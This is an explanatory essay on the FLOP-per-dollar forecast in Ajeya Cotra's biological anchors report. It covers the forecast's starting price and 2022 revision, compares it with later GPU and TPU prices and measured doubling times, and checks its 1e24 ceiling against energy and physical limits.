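# The FLOP-per-Dollar Forecast in Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors Report

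## The forecast, its place in the model and its starting price

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when an AI developer will be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model, meaning one whose effect on the world would at least match that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's median date was 2050; in 2022 she moved it to 2040. One input is a forecast of how many arithmetic operations a dollar will buy in each year from 2025 to 2100. The forecast starts at 4e17 operations per dollar in 2025 (a 4 followed by seventeen zeros) and doubles every 2.5 years, with a ceiling of 1e24.

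Cotra wrote that the hardware forecasts were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the quantitative estimates in the report. She added that she had not read the semiconductor industry's own technical forecasts or interviewed a hardware expert. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes both remarks while comparing Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament.

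### Operations, speed and price

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores in a format with a movable decimal point. Training a neural network consists almost entirely of these operations, so the total number of FLOP measures how much computation a training run took. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many writers use "FLOPS" for either. Another common unit, the petaflop/s-day, measures total computation despite the "/s" in its name. It equals 1e15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6e19 FLOP.

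Two measures of price follow. Dividing a chip's speed by its purchase price gives FLOP/s per dollar, which is handy for comparing chips but commonly leaves out the cost of running them, as Lennart Heim notes in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021). Cotra's measure is FLOP per dollar, the total number of operations that one dollar buys in a training run. For someone who rents a chip by the hour it is

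FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly rent

Utilisation is the share of the chip's advertised peak speed that a real training run achieves. It is always well below one because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. An owner replaces the 3,600 seconds with the chip's working life in seconds, and the rent with its total cost over that life. Peak speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits that store each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the peak speed of a recent chip.

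### How the price enters the model

The model compares two quantities. One is the training requirement, the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Cotra derives it from six hypotheses that tie the requirement to biology, for instance to the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, or to the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. A 2022 guide to the report by the research organisation Epoch AI gives medians of about 1e28 FLOP for the lifetime hypothesis and about 1e41 for evolution. Cotra's final requirement is a weighted probability distribution over all six hypotheses, with a further 10% for the chance that all six are too low.

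The other quantity is the computation that the best-funded developer can afford for a single training run in a given year, which is FLOP per dollar times the dollars spent on the run. Cotra assumes that this spending starts at $1 billion in 2025, doubles every two years at first and is capped at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis. The probability for a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the affordable amount.

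With Cotra's inputs, $1 billion in 2025 buys 4e17 × 1e9 = 4e26 FLOP. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The developer in her model can therefore afford about 4,000 such training runs in 2025, but would need 25 times as much compute to reach the median for the lifetime hypothesis. Heim stresses that price, spending and algorithmic progress multiply together. Getting ten times the FLOP per dollar therefore has the same effect as having ten times the money.

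The hardware curve begins in 2025 because Cotra expected an unusual burst of spending on training runs between 2020 and 2025, followed by slower growth. She estimated the price for 2020 and carried it forward to 2025.

### The curve and its ceiling

Before the ceiling comes into play, the forecast is a plain exponential, with t as the year:

F(t) = 4e17 × 2^((t − 2025) / 2.5)

The ceiling is 2.5 million times the starting value (1e24 ÷ 4e17). That is 21.3 doublings, which take 53 years, so the exponential would reach the ceiling in 2078.

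Cotra's curve flattens on the way. Heim describes all three of the affordability inputs as logistic curves: each grows at a constant exponential rate and then saturates. In its standard form, with the same three inputs, a logistic curve for the price of computing is

F(t) = 1e24 ÷ (1 + 2.5e6 × 2^(−(t − 2025) / 2.5))

| Year | Doublings since 2025 | FLOP per dollar, no ceiling | FLOP per dollar, logistic |
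|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 4.0e17 | 4.0e17 |
| 2035 | 4 | 6.4e18 | 6.4e18 |
| 2050 | 10 | 4.1e20 | 4.1e20 |
| 2075 | 20 | 4.2e23 | 3.0e23 |

The two columns agree to within a tenth of a percent in 2050. They part only in the 2070s; in 2078, where the exponential would hit the ceiling, the logistic curve stands at half of it, and it needs until about 2086 to reach 90%. On this reading the ceiling has next to no influence on the first half of the century. (Heim's description would also fit a curve that bends on a logarithmic scale, and such a curve would begin to slow a good deal earlier.)

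Heim and Epoch AI both summarise the forecast as levelling off after six orders of magnitude. They are rounding down, since the inputs imply a 2.5-million-fold increase, or 6.4 orders of magnitude. Counting from Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar gives exactly seven.

### Where 4e17 comes from

Cotra's reference machine was the V100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, the dominant maker of processors for AI. She took a rental price of about $1 an hour and a utilisation of one third. Nvidia advertised up to 1.25e14 FLOP/s for the V100 at 16-bit precision, so an hour at a third of peak yields

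1.25e14 × 1/3 × 3,600 = 1.5e17 FLOP

for one dollar. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, that is 1e17 in 2020. Five years at 2.5 years per doubling make two doublings, hence 4e17 in 2025.

Two figures from the period allow a check on the derivation. Cotra put the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, at 1.3e23 FLOP and its cost at roughly $1 million, which works out at 1.3e17 FLOP per dollar. This agrees with the derivation but is hardly independent of it, as she probably used the same price to get the cost. The second figure is the list price of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, which rented for $6.50 an hour in February 2018 and had a peak speed of 1.8e14 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*. That gives 1e17 FLOP per dollar at full speed, but only 3.3e16 at a third of full speed. Two years of progress at Cotra's rate would raise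 the lower figure to nearly 6e16 by early 2020. So 1e17 was, if anything, slightly high for a customer who paid list price, though the largest developers did not.

### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra raised the figure for 2025 from 4e17 to 3.8e18 and gave three reasons, which Hadshar quotes.

The V100 was the wrong chip to use for the 2020 starting price. It was the most advanced chip on public sale when Cotra wrote, but it was already becoming obsolete, and she later thought it better represented 2018 or 2019. Its successor, the A100, came out in 2020 and offered two to three times as much computation per dollar. A technical adviser had told Cotra how much more powerful the A100 was. Oddly, she used this in the 2020 report as evidence for a faster rate of improvement but still based the starting price on the V100.

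The second reason was that the hourly rental price of about $1 was what an ordinary customer might pay, and big companies pay less by another factor of two to three. Utilisation had also improved by a factor of 1.5, from around a third "maybe to ~50% or so".

The midpoints of the three ranges multiply to about 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5), which raises 4e17 to the revised figure of 3.75e18. The lower ends multiply to 6 and the upper ends to 13.5, so the same reasons could have supported any figure from 2.4e18 to 5.4e18.

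A factor of 9.4 is 3.2 doublings, or eight years of progress at 2.5 years per doubling. On the original curve, a dollar first buys 3.8e18 FLOP in 2033. Cotra treated the change as a one-time shift of the whole curve and kept the same doubling time. If the ceiling is also unchanged, it is only 5.4 orders of magnitude above the new starting point, and the exponential reaches it in 2070 instead of 2078.

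The three corrections differ in kind, which affects how much to trust their combined result. Swapping the chip updates a baseline that was about three years out of date. The better utilisation is a real gain, but it has little room to improve further, since a run that already achieves 50% can at most double. The discount changes whose price the forecast describes, from a customer's to a large company's, and reflects no change in technology. That choice seems right for this model, which is concerned with what the best-funded developer in the world can afford. It also means that no single market price can confirm or refute the revised figure.

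### Against the prices of 2025 and 2026

Cotra's forecast is in 2020 dollars, so a fair test has to adjust for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so a 2020 dollar corresponds to about $1.25 in 2025 and buys 1.25 times as much computing as a 2025 dollar. Her V100 figure used 16-bit arithmetic, so the comparison should also start with 16-bit performance. For utilisation, 40% is a reasonable middle value between her old assumption and her new one.

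Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, has a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 40% of that peak, it performs 1.4e18 operations in an hour. If the hour costs $2, a dollar buys 7e17 FLOP, or 9e17 after correcting for inflation to 2020 dollars. Nvidia's later B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a peak of about 2.25e15 FLOP/s. At $4 an hour, a dollar buys 8e17 FLOP, or 1e18 after the same correction. The B200 is more than twice as fast, but at twice the rent, a dollar buys only slightly more computation.

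Those rents are round numbers and change from month to month, but they would have to be far off to change the conclusion. The original forecast of 4e17 would have been too optimistic for 2025 only if an H100 had rented for more than $4.45 an hour, or a B200 for more than $10. For the revised forecast of 3.8e18 to come true, an H100 would have had to rent for 47 cents an hour, less than half of what Cotra assumed for a V100 five years earlier, and a B200 for $1.07. By the start of 2026 the forecasts rise to 5.3e17 and 5.0e18, and an H100 falls between them at any rent from 36 cents to $3.37 an hour. That range includes rents 50% above or below $2. For people renting chips, FLOP per dollar therefore lies between the two forecasts and much nearer the original.

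Buying chips gives more computation per dollar than renting them. Suppose a company buys B200s, runs them around the clock for four years, and spends a total of $60,000 per chip, including its share of the servers, network, building and electricity. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs 1.1e23 operations in that time, which is 1.9e18 per dollar, or 2.4e18 per 2020 dollar. To reach 3.8e18, the total would have to fall to about $37,000 per chip. Nvidia's prices make that difficult. In its data on the performance per dollar of AI chips, Epoch AI notes that most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, whose processors carry relatively high margins and so deliver less performance per dollar than the best alternative.

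That alternative is Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch AI lists at 3.6e12 bit-operations per second per dollar, in 2025 dollars. This unit weights each operation by its number of bits, so the figure equals 2.25e11 FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits. Over four years at 40% utilization, a dollar spent on the chip alone buys 1.1e19 FLOP. If power, buildings and networking double the total cost, a dollar buys 5.7e18 FLOP, or 7e18 in 2020 dollars.

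| Kind of price | FLOP per 2020 dollar | Relative to 4e17 | Relative to 3.8e18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, rent of $2 an hour | 9e17 | 2.2 times | 0.23 times |
| B200, rent of $4 an hour | 1.0e18 | 2.5 times | 0.27 times |
| B200, owned, $60,000 over four years | 2.4e18 | 6 times | 0.6 times |
| TPU v6e, owned, at twice the chip's price | 7e18 | 18 times | 1.9 times |

The original starting price was too low for every buyer in the table, by a factor of two for renters and by much more for owners. The revised price is about four times too high for renters, which is equivalent to some five years of progress at Cotra's rate. For owners, it falls between the Nvidia and Google figures, less than a factor of two from each, and an error of that size is small in a model whose requirements span thirteen orders of magnitude.

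Lower-precision arithmetic slightly strengthens the case for the revised forecast. Cotra expected deep learning to gain a factor of about two from switching to 8-bit arithmetic, and developers have since trained large models that way. If a training run gets the full gain, someone who owns a B200 gets 4.7e18 FLOP per dollar, which exceeds the revised forecast, while someone who rents an H100 gets 1.8e18, half the forecast.

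Hadshar had already reached a similar ordering in July 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for the graphics processors with the best price-performance was then about 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar. That was higher than Cotra's revised figure for 2025 and about six times the tournament's median of 7e17 for 2024, which was a forecast based on retail prices at launch.

The model needs the owner's price, which is also the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* describes a large gap between what technology companies pay internally and what customers pay for the same computation. It adds that Google may pay less per hour for a TPU, but first had to pay to develop several generations of the chip. The 7e18 figure excludes that development cost. A developer that had to design its own processors before training on them would get fewer operations per dollar, and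 the size of the reduction would depend on how many chips it built.

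## How fast the price of computing falls

Cotra's forecast assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar buys about 32% more computation each year. She chose this rate as a compromise between two past trends. Moore's law, in the loose sense that computing power doubles every one to two years, described progress reasonably well until the mid-2000s. From about 2008 to 2018, she estimates, FLOP per dollar took three to four years to double. Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* quotes her short explanation for the choice in full and disputes it.

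Other things being equal, Cotra gave more weight to the recent decade, whose slow growth probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change in the underlying technology, and she didn't think it made sense to extrapolate ten slow years over a period several times as long. She also thought the A100's improvement over the V100 suggested a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years. Nvidia released the V100 in 2017 and the A100 in 2020, so a two- to threefold gain in FLOP per dollar implies a doubling time of 1.9 to 3 years. That range is consistent with her estimate, though a single pair of chips is weak evidence for a trend.

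In an appendix, which Heim summarises, Cotra listed where the gains of the next 20 years might come from. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of about 3, and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Three economic effects would each add a factor of 2 as progress slows: chipmakers spread their research costs over more years, buyers keep each chip for longer, and larger-scale, more specialised production makes chips cheaper. Together these factors multiply to 144, or 7.2 doublings in 20 years, which is one every 2.8 years. Doubling every 2.5 years would give a factor of 256, and the difference would have to come from improvements she could not name or from new technologies such as optical computing.

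Cotra considered all of this tentative, and wrote that talking to a hardware expert "could easily change my mind" (quoted by Hadshar). She thought the forecast was most reliable until about 2040 and likely to be wrong after that.

### Where the historical rates come from

Most of the long-run figures come from a few overlapping datasets, which AI Impacts compared in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). The economist William Nordhaus found that computing power per dollar grew by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 1.6 years. Growth was under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, then around 80% from 1980 on. Muehlhauser and Rieber found about the same average up to 2014. Both studies draw heavily on data that the roboticist Hans Moravec had collected, so their agreement only weakly confirms the figure.

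Those studies counted general computer instructions. Sandberg and Bostrom also counted floating-point operations, using a separate dataset of processor prices, and found that the number a dollar buys doubled only every 2.3 years. For the arithmetic used to train neural networks, Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years is therefore close to the average since the 1940s, and her estimate of one to two years for the earlier era overstates how fast prices fell.

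The slow decade appears in AI Impacts' own data. Between about 2011 and 2017, the price of the cheapest 32-bit arithmetic fell at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, a halving time of 3.0 to 4.8 years. Other estimates from that time vary widely. A 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal, which Epoch AI cites, found that graphics processors (GPUs) took 4.4 years to double their performance per dollar at 32 bits and 3.0 years at 16 bits. With an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, the 16-bit figure dropped to 1.8 years, but that estimate used only nine data points. The numbers from Median Group, a small research group, are hard to use. Barnett cites the group for a doubling time of 3.5 years over the preceding decade, while Epoch AI lists 1.5 years for the group's 2018 study and mentions errors in it that the group has since corrected.

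### The case for a slower rate

Barnett expects the price of computing to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approach physical limits. He attributes the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could keep raising clock speeds without overheating the processor. He also notes that performance growth among the world's fastest supercomputers has steadily slowed. He finds Cotra's appeal to the older trend weak and the A100 comparison weaker still, because he finds it hard to imagine that engineers will suddenly find a much faster paradigm after a decade of slow progress. He gives a 20% chance that the trend becomes robustly faster over the next 20 years and holds that pace for another 30, and an 80% chance that the report's hardware milestones are too optimistic.

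The end of Dennard scaling matters less for AI than for ordinary software, because it mainly limited the speed of a single processor core, and neural networks train on thousands of cores in parallel. One commenter on Barnett's post argued that the relevant price is that of large training runs, where specialised chips, better networking and lower precision should bring faster gains, perhaps for ten years but not permanently. Heim replied that peak speed is a poor guide to the speed of real AI workloads. He noted that the open-source group EleutherAI had named the connections between chips as its bottleneck in training the language model GPT-NeoX-20B.

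Others have also assumed or predicted slow progress. *AI and Compute*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, assumed that the price of computing would halve every four years in its central case and every two years in its fastest. In the forecasting tournament that Hadshar analysed, the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a halving time of 4.1 years. Much of the gap between their forecast and Cotra's exists because the question excluded gains specific to machine learning. They also seem to have expected less from new technologies in later decades.

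The tournament figure deserves little weight, however. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and many forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices higher than those already on the market. Their medians put 2050 at about 5.7e19 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 is 4.2e18, so the price would have to halve only about every seven years to reach that level in 2050, which few of the forecasters can have meant.

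### The case for acceleration

The futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted computing power per dollar across the twentieth century and got a curve that bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, which means the doubling time keeps shrinking. A 2023 essay, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, adds one point to the curve, a $270 AMD graphics card. Its fit gives a doubling time of 0.93 years for 2023 and roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, where a constant rate would give about tenfold. The essay argues that each technology starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens, so a measurement over ten or fifteen years includes one technology's flattening but not the next one's takeoff.

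Cotra used the same history more cautiously, as a reason not to extrapolate the slow decade. The stronger claim has little behind it. The author fitted the curve by eye, and commenters asked what theory would predict a double exponential. One of them, a former chip designer, pointed out that successive hundredfold gains had taken 6, 9 and 11 years since 1997. Those are doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years, so they have been getting longer. (The numbers come from a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts had called dubious for its missing citations.)

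A doubling time of 0.93 years would have multiplied computation per dollar nearly eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, computation per dollar for the average AI chip sold rose 2.5-fold. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because Kurzweil's curve follows the best available hardware, not the average purchase.

In the comments, the author defended the forecast on economic grounds, arguing that prices can fall even if chips hardly get faster. Nvidia's margins leave some room for that. According to a commenter, Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion in the financial year to January 2024, with $17 billion in cost of revenue and $9 billion in research and development. If its prices had covered only those two costs, a dollar would have bought 2.3 times as much computing. That would be a one-time gain equal to about three years of progress at Cotra's rate.

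### What researchers have measured

Epoch AI's 2022 measurement is the closest to Cotra's number. Epoch AI merged two lists of GPUs, removed duplicates and models from before 2006, and fitted an exponential to the peak 32-bit speed per dollar of the remaining 470. The doubling time was 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 models commonly used for machine learning, it was 2.07 years, with a wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had bought better GPUs as their budgets grew. The GPUs with the highest speed per dollar in each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. The data cover all of Cotra's slow decade, so her doubling time of three to four years for that period was probably too pessimistic, at least for GPUs as a class.

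A year later, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated that computing per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. It spread each chip's launch price over two years of use, following Cotra's method. For chips without a clear launch price, it used Google's cloud rental price minus an assumed 40% profit margin. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts Epoch AI's hardware data at 32-bit peak speed and in 2024 dollars. It gives no growth rate and is not independent evidence.

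Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit speed rose by 62.3% a year and launch prices by 14.8%. Speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year at 16 bits and 31.3% at 32 bits, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. It grew slightly more slowly for the most powerful chip of each year than for the full range.

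Epoch AI's 2026 series instead weights chips by spending. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold that quarter by what their owners paid for them. It covers 24 chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval for the annual rise is 36% to 66%, and Cotra's 32% is just below it.

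| Measurement | Chips | Peak speed at | Price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32 bits | purchase | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | 32 bits | purchase or adjusted rent | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32 bits | launch, not adjusted for inflation | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same | 16 bits | the same | 2.0 years |
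| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips by spending, 2023–2025 | all precisions, weighted by bits | purchase or procurement cost | 1.7 years |

### Why the rates differ

Numerical precision accounts for the difference between the two Nvidia rates. Nvidia's datacentre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for the earlier years. Nvidia then added 16-bit support and tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, which together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Growth of 40.8% a year over 18 years multiplies speed per dollar about 470 times. Without the tenfold jump, speed per dollar would have grown about 47 times, doubling every 3.2 years. This crude calculation suggests that Barnett and his critics were each describing part of the same record, which combines a slow underlying trend with a large gain from building chips for AI.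 Doubling every 2.5 years over many decades would require either more jumps of that size or a faster underlying trend.

Epoch AI's 2026 figure, by contrast, weights operations by their bits, so a chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision scores the same at both precisions. The figure therefore leaves out whatever developers gained in those years by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training.

All five rates use the manufacturers' peak speeds, whereas Cotra's forecast concerns the operations a training run actually performs. Machine-learning training achieves between 20% and 70% of peak, according to Epoch AI. A trend in peak speed therefore leaves out changes in utilisation, such as the rise from a third to a half that Cotra described in 2022. Utilisation could also fall if memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, became the main constraint on training. Del Sozzo and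 colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by only 7.8% a year, a rate that doubles it in nine years, so effective FLOP per dollar would then grow far more slowly than the peak figures.

The sources also measure price differently. Cotra forecast in constant dollars, but Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices without adjusting for inflation. US inflation averaged about 2.5% a year over their period, and correcting for it raises the 16-bit rate to about 44% a year, a doubling time of 1.9 years. Epoch AI corrects for inflation, but it counts Nvidia's chips at their sale price and Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. A shift in spending from Nvidia to Google would therefore raise the average even if no chip improved. None of the series tracks market rental prices over time.

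The biggest weakness of the 1.7-year figure is the short period it covers. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips went from no sales to 79% of spending by the end of 2025. The estimate depends on how one fits a trend line to those two stretches. The total gain between the first and last quarters was 2.5-fold, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. Growth had dropped to between 2% and 3% a quarter by the last quarter of 2025, when the switch to Blackwell was mostly complete. The published interval comes from resampling twelve quarters that contain only one change of chip generation, so it probably understates the uncertainty about the long-run rate.

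For the years up to 2040, where Cotra trusted her forecast most, the longer series support a doubling time between 2 and 3 years. From 2025 to 2040, FLOP per dollar would rise 64-fold at 2.5 years per doubling, about 450-fold at 1.7 years and 20-fold at Barnett's 3.5. The GPU data help little beyond 2040, because even the longest series covers only 18 years of one technology, while the forecast covers 75 years. Only the record since the 1940s spans several technologies. Its average is near Cotra's rate, but Nordhaus's measure took more than 2.6 years to double in both the 1960s and the 1970s.

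## The ceiling on FLOP per dollar

Cotra's model runs to 2100, which is too long for exponential growth to continue without some limit. If FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, it would double 30 times after 2025, and by 2100 a dollar would buy 4.3e26 FLOP, a billion times as much as in 2025. The ceiling of 1e24 cuts the 2100 figure by a factor of about 430.

Cotra based the ceiling on historical growth rather than physics. Computing power per dollar had grown by about 12 orders of magnitude between the 1960s and the 2020s, and according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she allowed half that many, or about six, for the rest of this century. Six orders of magnitude above 4e17 FLOP per dollar is 4e23, or 1e24 to the nearest power of ten.

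The historical part of this holds up if one counts general computer instructions. AI Impacts gives a gain of 14.2 orders of magnitude over the 74 years to 2014, or 11.5 per 60 years. Floating-point operations got cheaper more slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom found a doubling time of 2.3 years, which gives a gain of 7.9 orders of magnitude over 60 years. Half of that would put the ceiling at about 3e21, some 300 times lower. The choice of one half is a guess in either case.

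### How far the foreseeable gains reach

The 144-fold gain in Cotra's appendix on the next 20 years would raise FLOP per dollar from her 2020 figure of 1e17 to 1.4e19 around 2040. On a logarithmic scale, that is less than a third of the way to the ceiling, which is another 70,000 times higher, or 16 more doublings.

Most of the gains in the appendix can also happen only once. She expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a sixfold gain within five to ten years, combining a factor of 3 from cheaper communication with a factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic. Hadshar quotes her reasoning that moving data accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a GPU, and that chips with memory closer to the arithmetic units could bring that cost more in line with the cost of the arithmetic. Her factor of 3 looks a little high, because if communication cost exactly as much as arithmetic, the total would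 fall to between 40% and 60% of its old level, a gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times. Developers have already achieved much of the gain from 8-bit arithmetic.

Two of the three economic factors, longer-lived designs and longer use of each chip, arise only if progress slows. They would partly offset a slowdown, but neither can add much to the trend before progress slows. The last factor of 2, from larger scale and closer optimisation, brings the cost of the hardware down towards the cost of the electricity it uses.

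Cotra named optical computing first among the new technologies that might provide the remaining growth, since some companies were already working on it. She considered three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing more distant. She wrote that she would bet that FLOP per dollar would eventually pass the plateau of conventional chips, "potentially reaching values multiple orders of magnitude higher". Nearly all of this growth would have to happen after 2040, in the part of the forecast she trusted least.

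### What electricity allows

However cheap chips become, someone has to pay for the power. American industrial customers paid about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2023. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so a dollar buys 3.6e7 joules, and performing 1e24 FLOP with that much energy takes a chip that achieves

1e24 ÷ 3.6e7 = 2.8e16 FLOP per joule

even if the hardware, the building and the cooling are free. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed achieves 1.4e12. The ceiling therefore requires chips about 20,000 times as efficient.

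Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the electricity for an H100 at around $3,000 over five years, compared with a purchase price of $30,000. But if chips never became more energy-efficient than the H100, electricity alone would limit a dollar to 5e19 FLOP, a level that Cotra's curve passes in 2042.

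How much more efficient can they become? Ho and colleagues estimate the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in practically all of today's processors. They add up the energy needed to switch the transistors and the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has around 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of them switch at a time, so the minimum is 30 switches per operation. The maximum of 3,000 allows for control circuits and other overhead. In the best case, the wires could be 12.5 nanometres long and run at 0.1 volts, compared with roughly 240 nanometres and 0.7 volts in an H100. Random draws from these ranges give a central estimate of 4.7e15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders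 of magnitude, or a factor of five.

Higher precision takes more energy. Simple binary multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the energy grows with the square of the number of bits. At 16 bits the limit is 2.9e14 FLOP per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The table converts the limits into prices, again assuming free hardware, and gives the year in which Cotra's exponential would reach each one.

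| Precision | Limit in FLOP per joule | FLOP per dollar at 10 cents per kWh | How far 1e24 exceeds it | Year the exponential reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2.9e14 | 1.1e22 | 95 times | 2062 |
| 8 bits | 1.2e15 | 4.2e22 | 24 times | 2067 |
| 4 bits | 4.7e15 | 1.7e23 | 6 times | 2072 |

For 16-bit arithmetic, the ceiling is nearly three standard deviations above the central estimate, so conventional chips will almost certainly not reach it. For 4-bit arithmetic, it is only about one standard deviation above, which gives conventional chips about one chance in seven of reaching it if the uncertainty is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. The 4-bit row assumes that a 4-bit operation contributes as much to training as a 16-bit one. Every row also makes the generous assumption that hardware is free. If electricity made up half the total cost, every FLOP-per-dollar figure in the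 table would be halved.

GPUs could reach the limit on energy efficiency well before the dates in the table. Their operations per joule have doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate they would achieve the remaining 200-fold gain by the mid-2040s. After that, cheaper hardware could still lower the price of computing, but only until electricity made up the whole cost.

Physics sets a looser limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3e-21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3e20 erasures.

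At 2.8e16 FLOP per joule, each operation could therefore erase about 11,000 bits. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, which lowers the number to between 110 and 1,100 bits, still more than the 30 switches of the leanest 4-bit multiplier. So 1e24 FLOP per dollar doesn't violate thermodynamics. The obstacles are wires, voltages and overhead. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates the remaining gain at about two orders of magnitude for the current technology and six for hardware that approaches Landauer's limit. Cotra's ceiling requires a gain of 4.3 orders of magnitude. The estimate of two orders comes from Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold gain, so it doesn't independently confirm Ho and colleagues' work.

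Cheaper power could make the ceiling reachable only in the 4-bit case, where electricity would have to cost 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A few desert solar projects have sold power for less than that, but they generate it only during the day. At 16 bits, electricity would have to cost a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, and no existing source comes close. Energy prices have also fallen far more slowly than hardware prices.

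### Hardware beyond conventional chips

The estimate for CMOS leaves out most of the technologies on Cotra's list. Of these, reversible computing addresses the energy limit most directly. Ordinary logic discards intermediate results and loses the energy stored in its circuits as heat. Reversible logic keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it can in principle recover most of that energy, and Landauer's limit doesn't constrain it. Forethought expects it could go beyond six orders of magnitude. A sceptical essay, *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, objects that error correction is harder, the designs are more complicated and perfect reversibility is impossible. It considers reversible computing most attractive in space, where energy is expensive and heat is a problem.

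Optical computing uses light instead of electric current. Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?* describes recent results suggesting it has an advantage in some of the calculations neural networks depend on. In the comments on *Quantum Computing, Photonics, and Energy Bottlenecks for AGI*, a critic objected that just transmitting an 8-bit value as an analogue light signal takes more energy than multiplying two 8-bit numbers with transistors. The author replied that the critic was confusing photonic computing with optical transistors, which are only one possible component of it.

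The case for using light is stronger for moving data than for arithmetic. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, sending one bit across a present-day chip takes about four times the energy of a 16-bit operation, and sending it off the chip takes roughly 7 to 70 times as much. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that optical links use less energy than electrical ones, but that the materials are hard to combine with silicon. Better links would help with the communication costs in Cotra's appendix but would not by themselves make the arithmetic cheaper.

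Stacking transistors in layers shortens the wires but makes heat harder to remove and does little to lower the cost of each transistor. In the discussion under *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a commenter from the chip industry explained that nobody knows how to make several layers without a roughly proportional number of manufacturing passes. Every pass can also ruin the chip. If the risk is 1% per pass, 90% of chips survive ten passes and 37% survive a hundred. Flash memory is the easiest case because its structure is very regular, but even there manufacturers have had trouble going beyond about 128 layers in one stack.

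Quantum computers look like the weakest candidate. They speed up only a few kinds of problem, and they need extreme cold as well as many extra components to correct errors.

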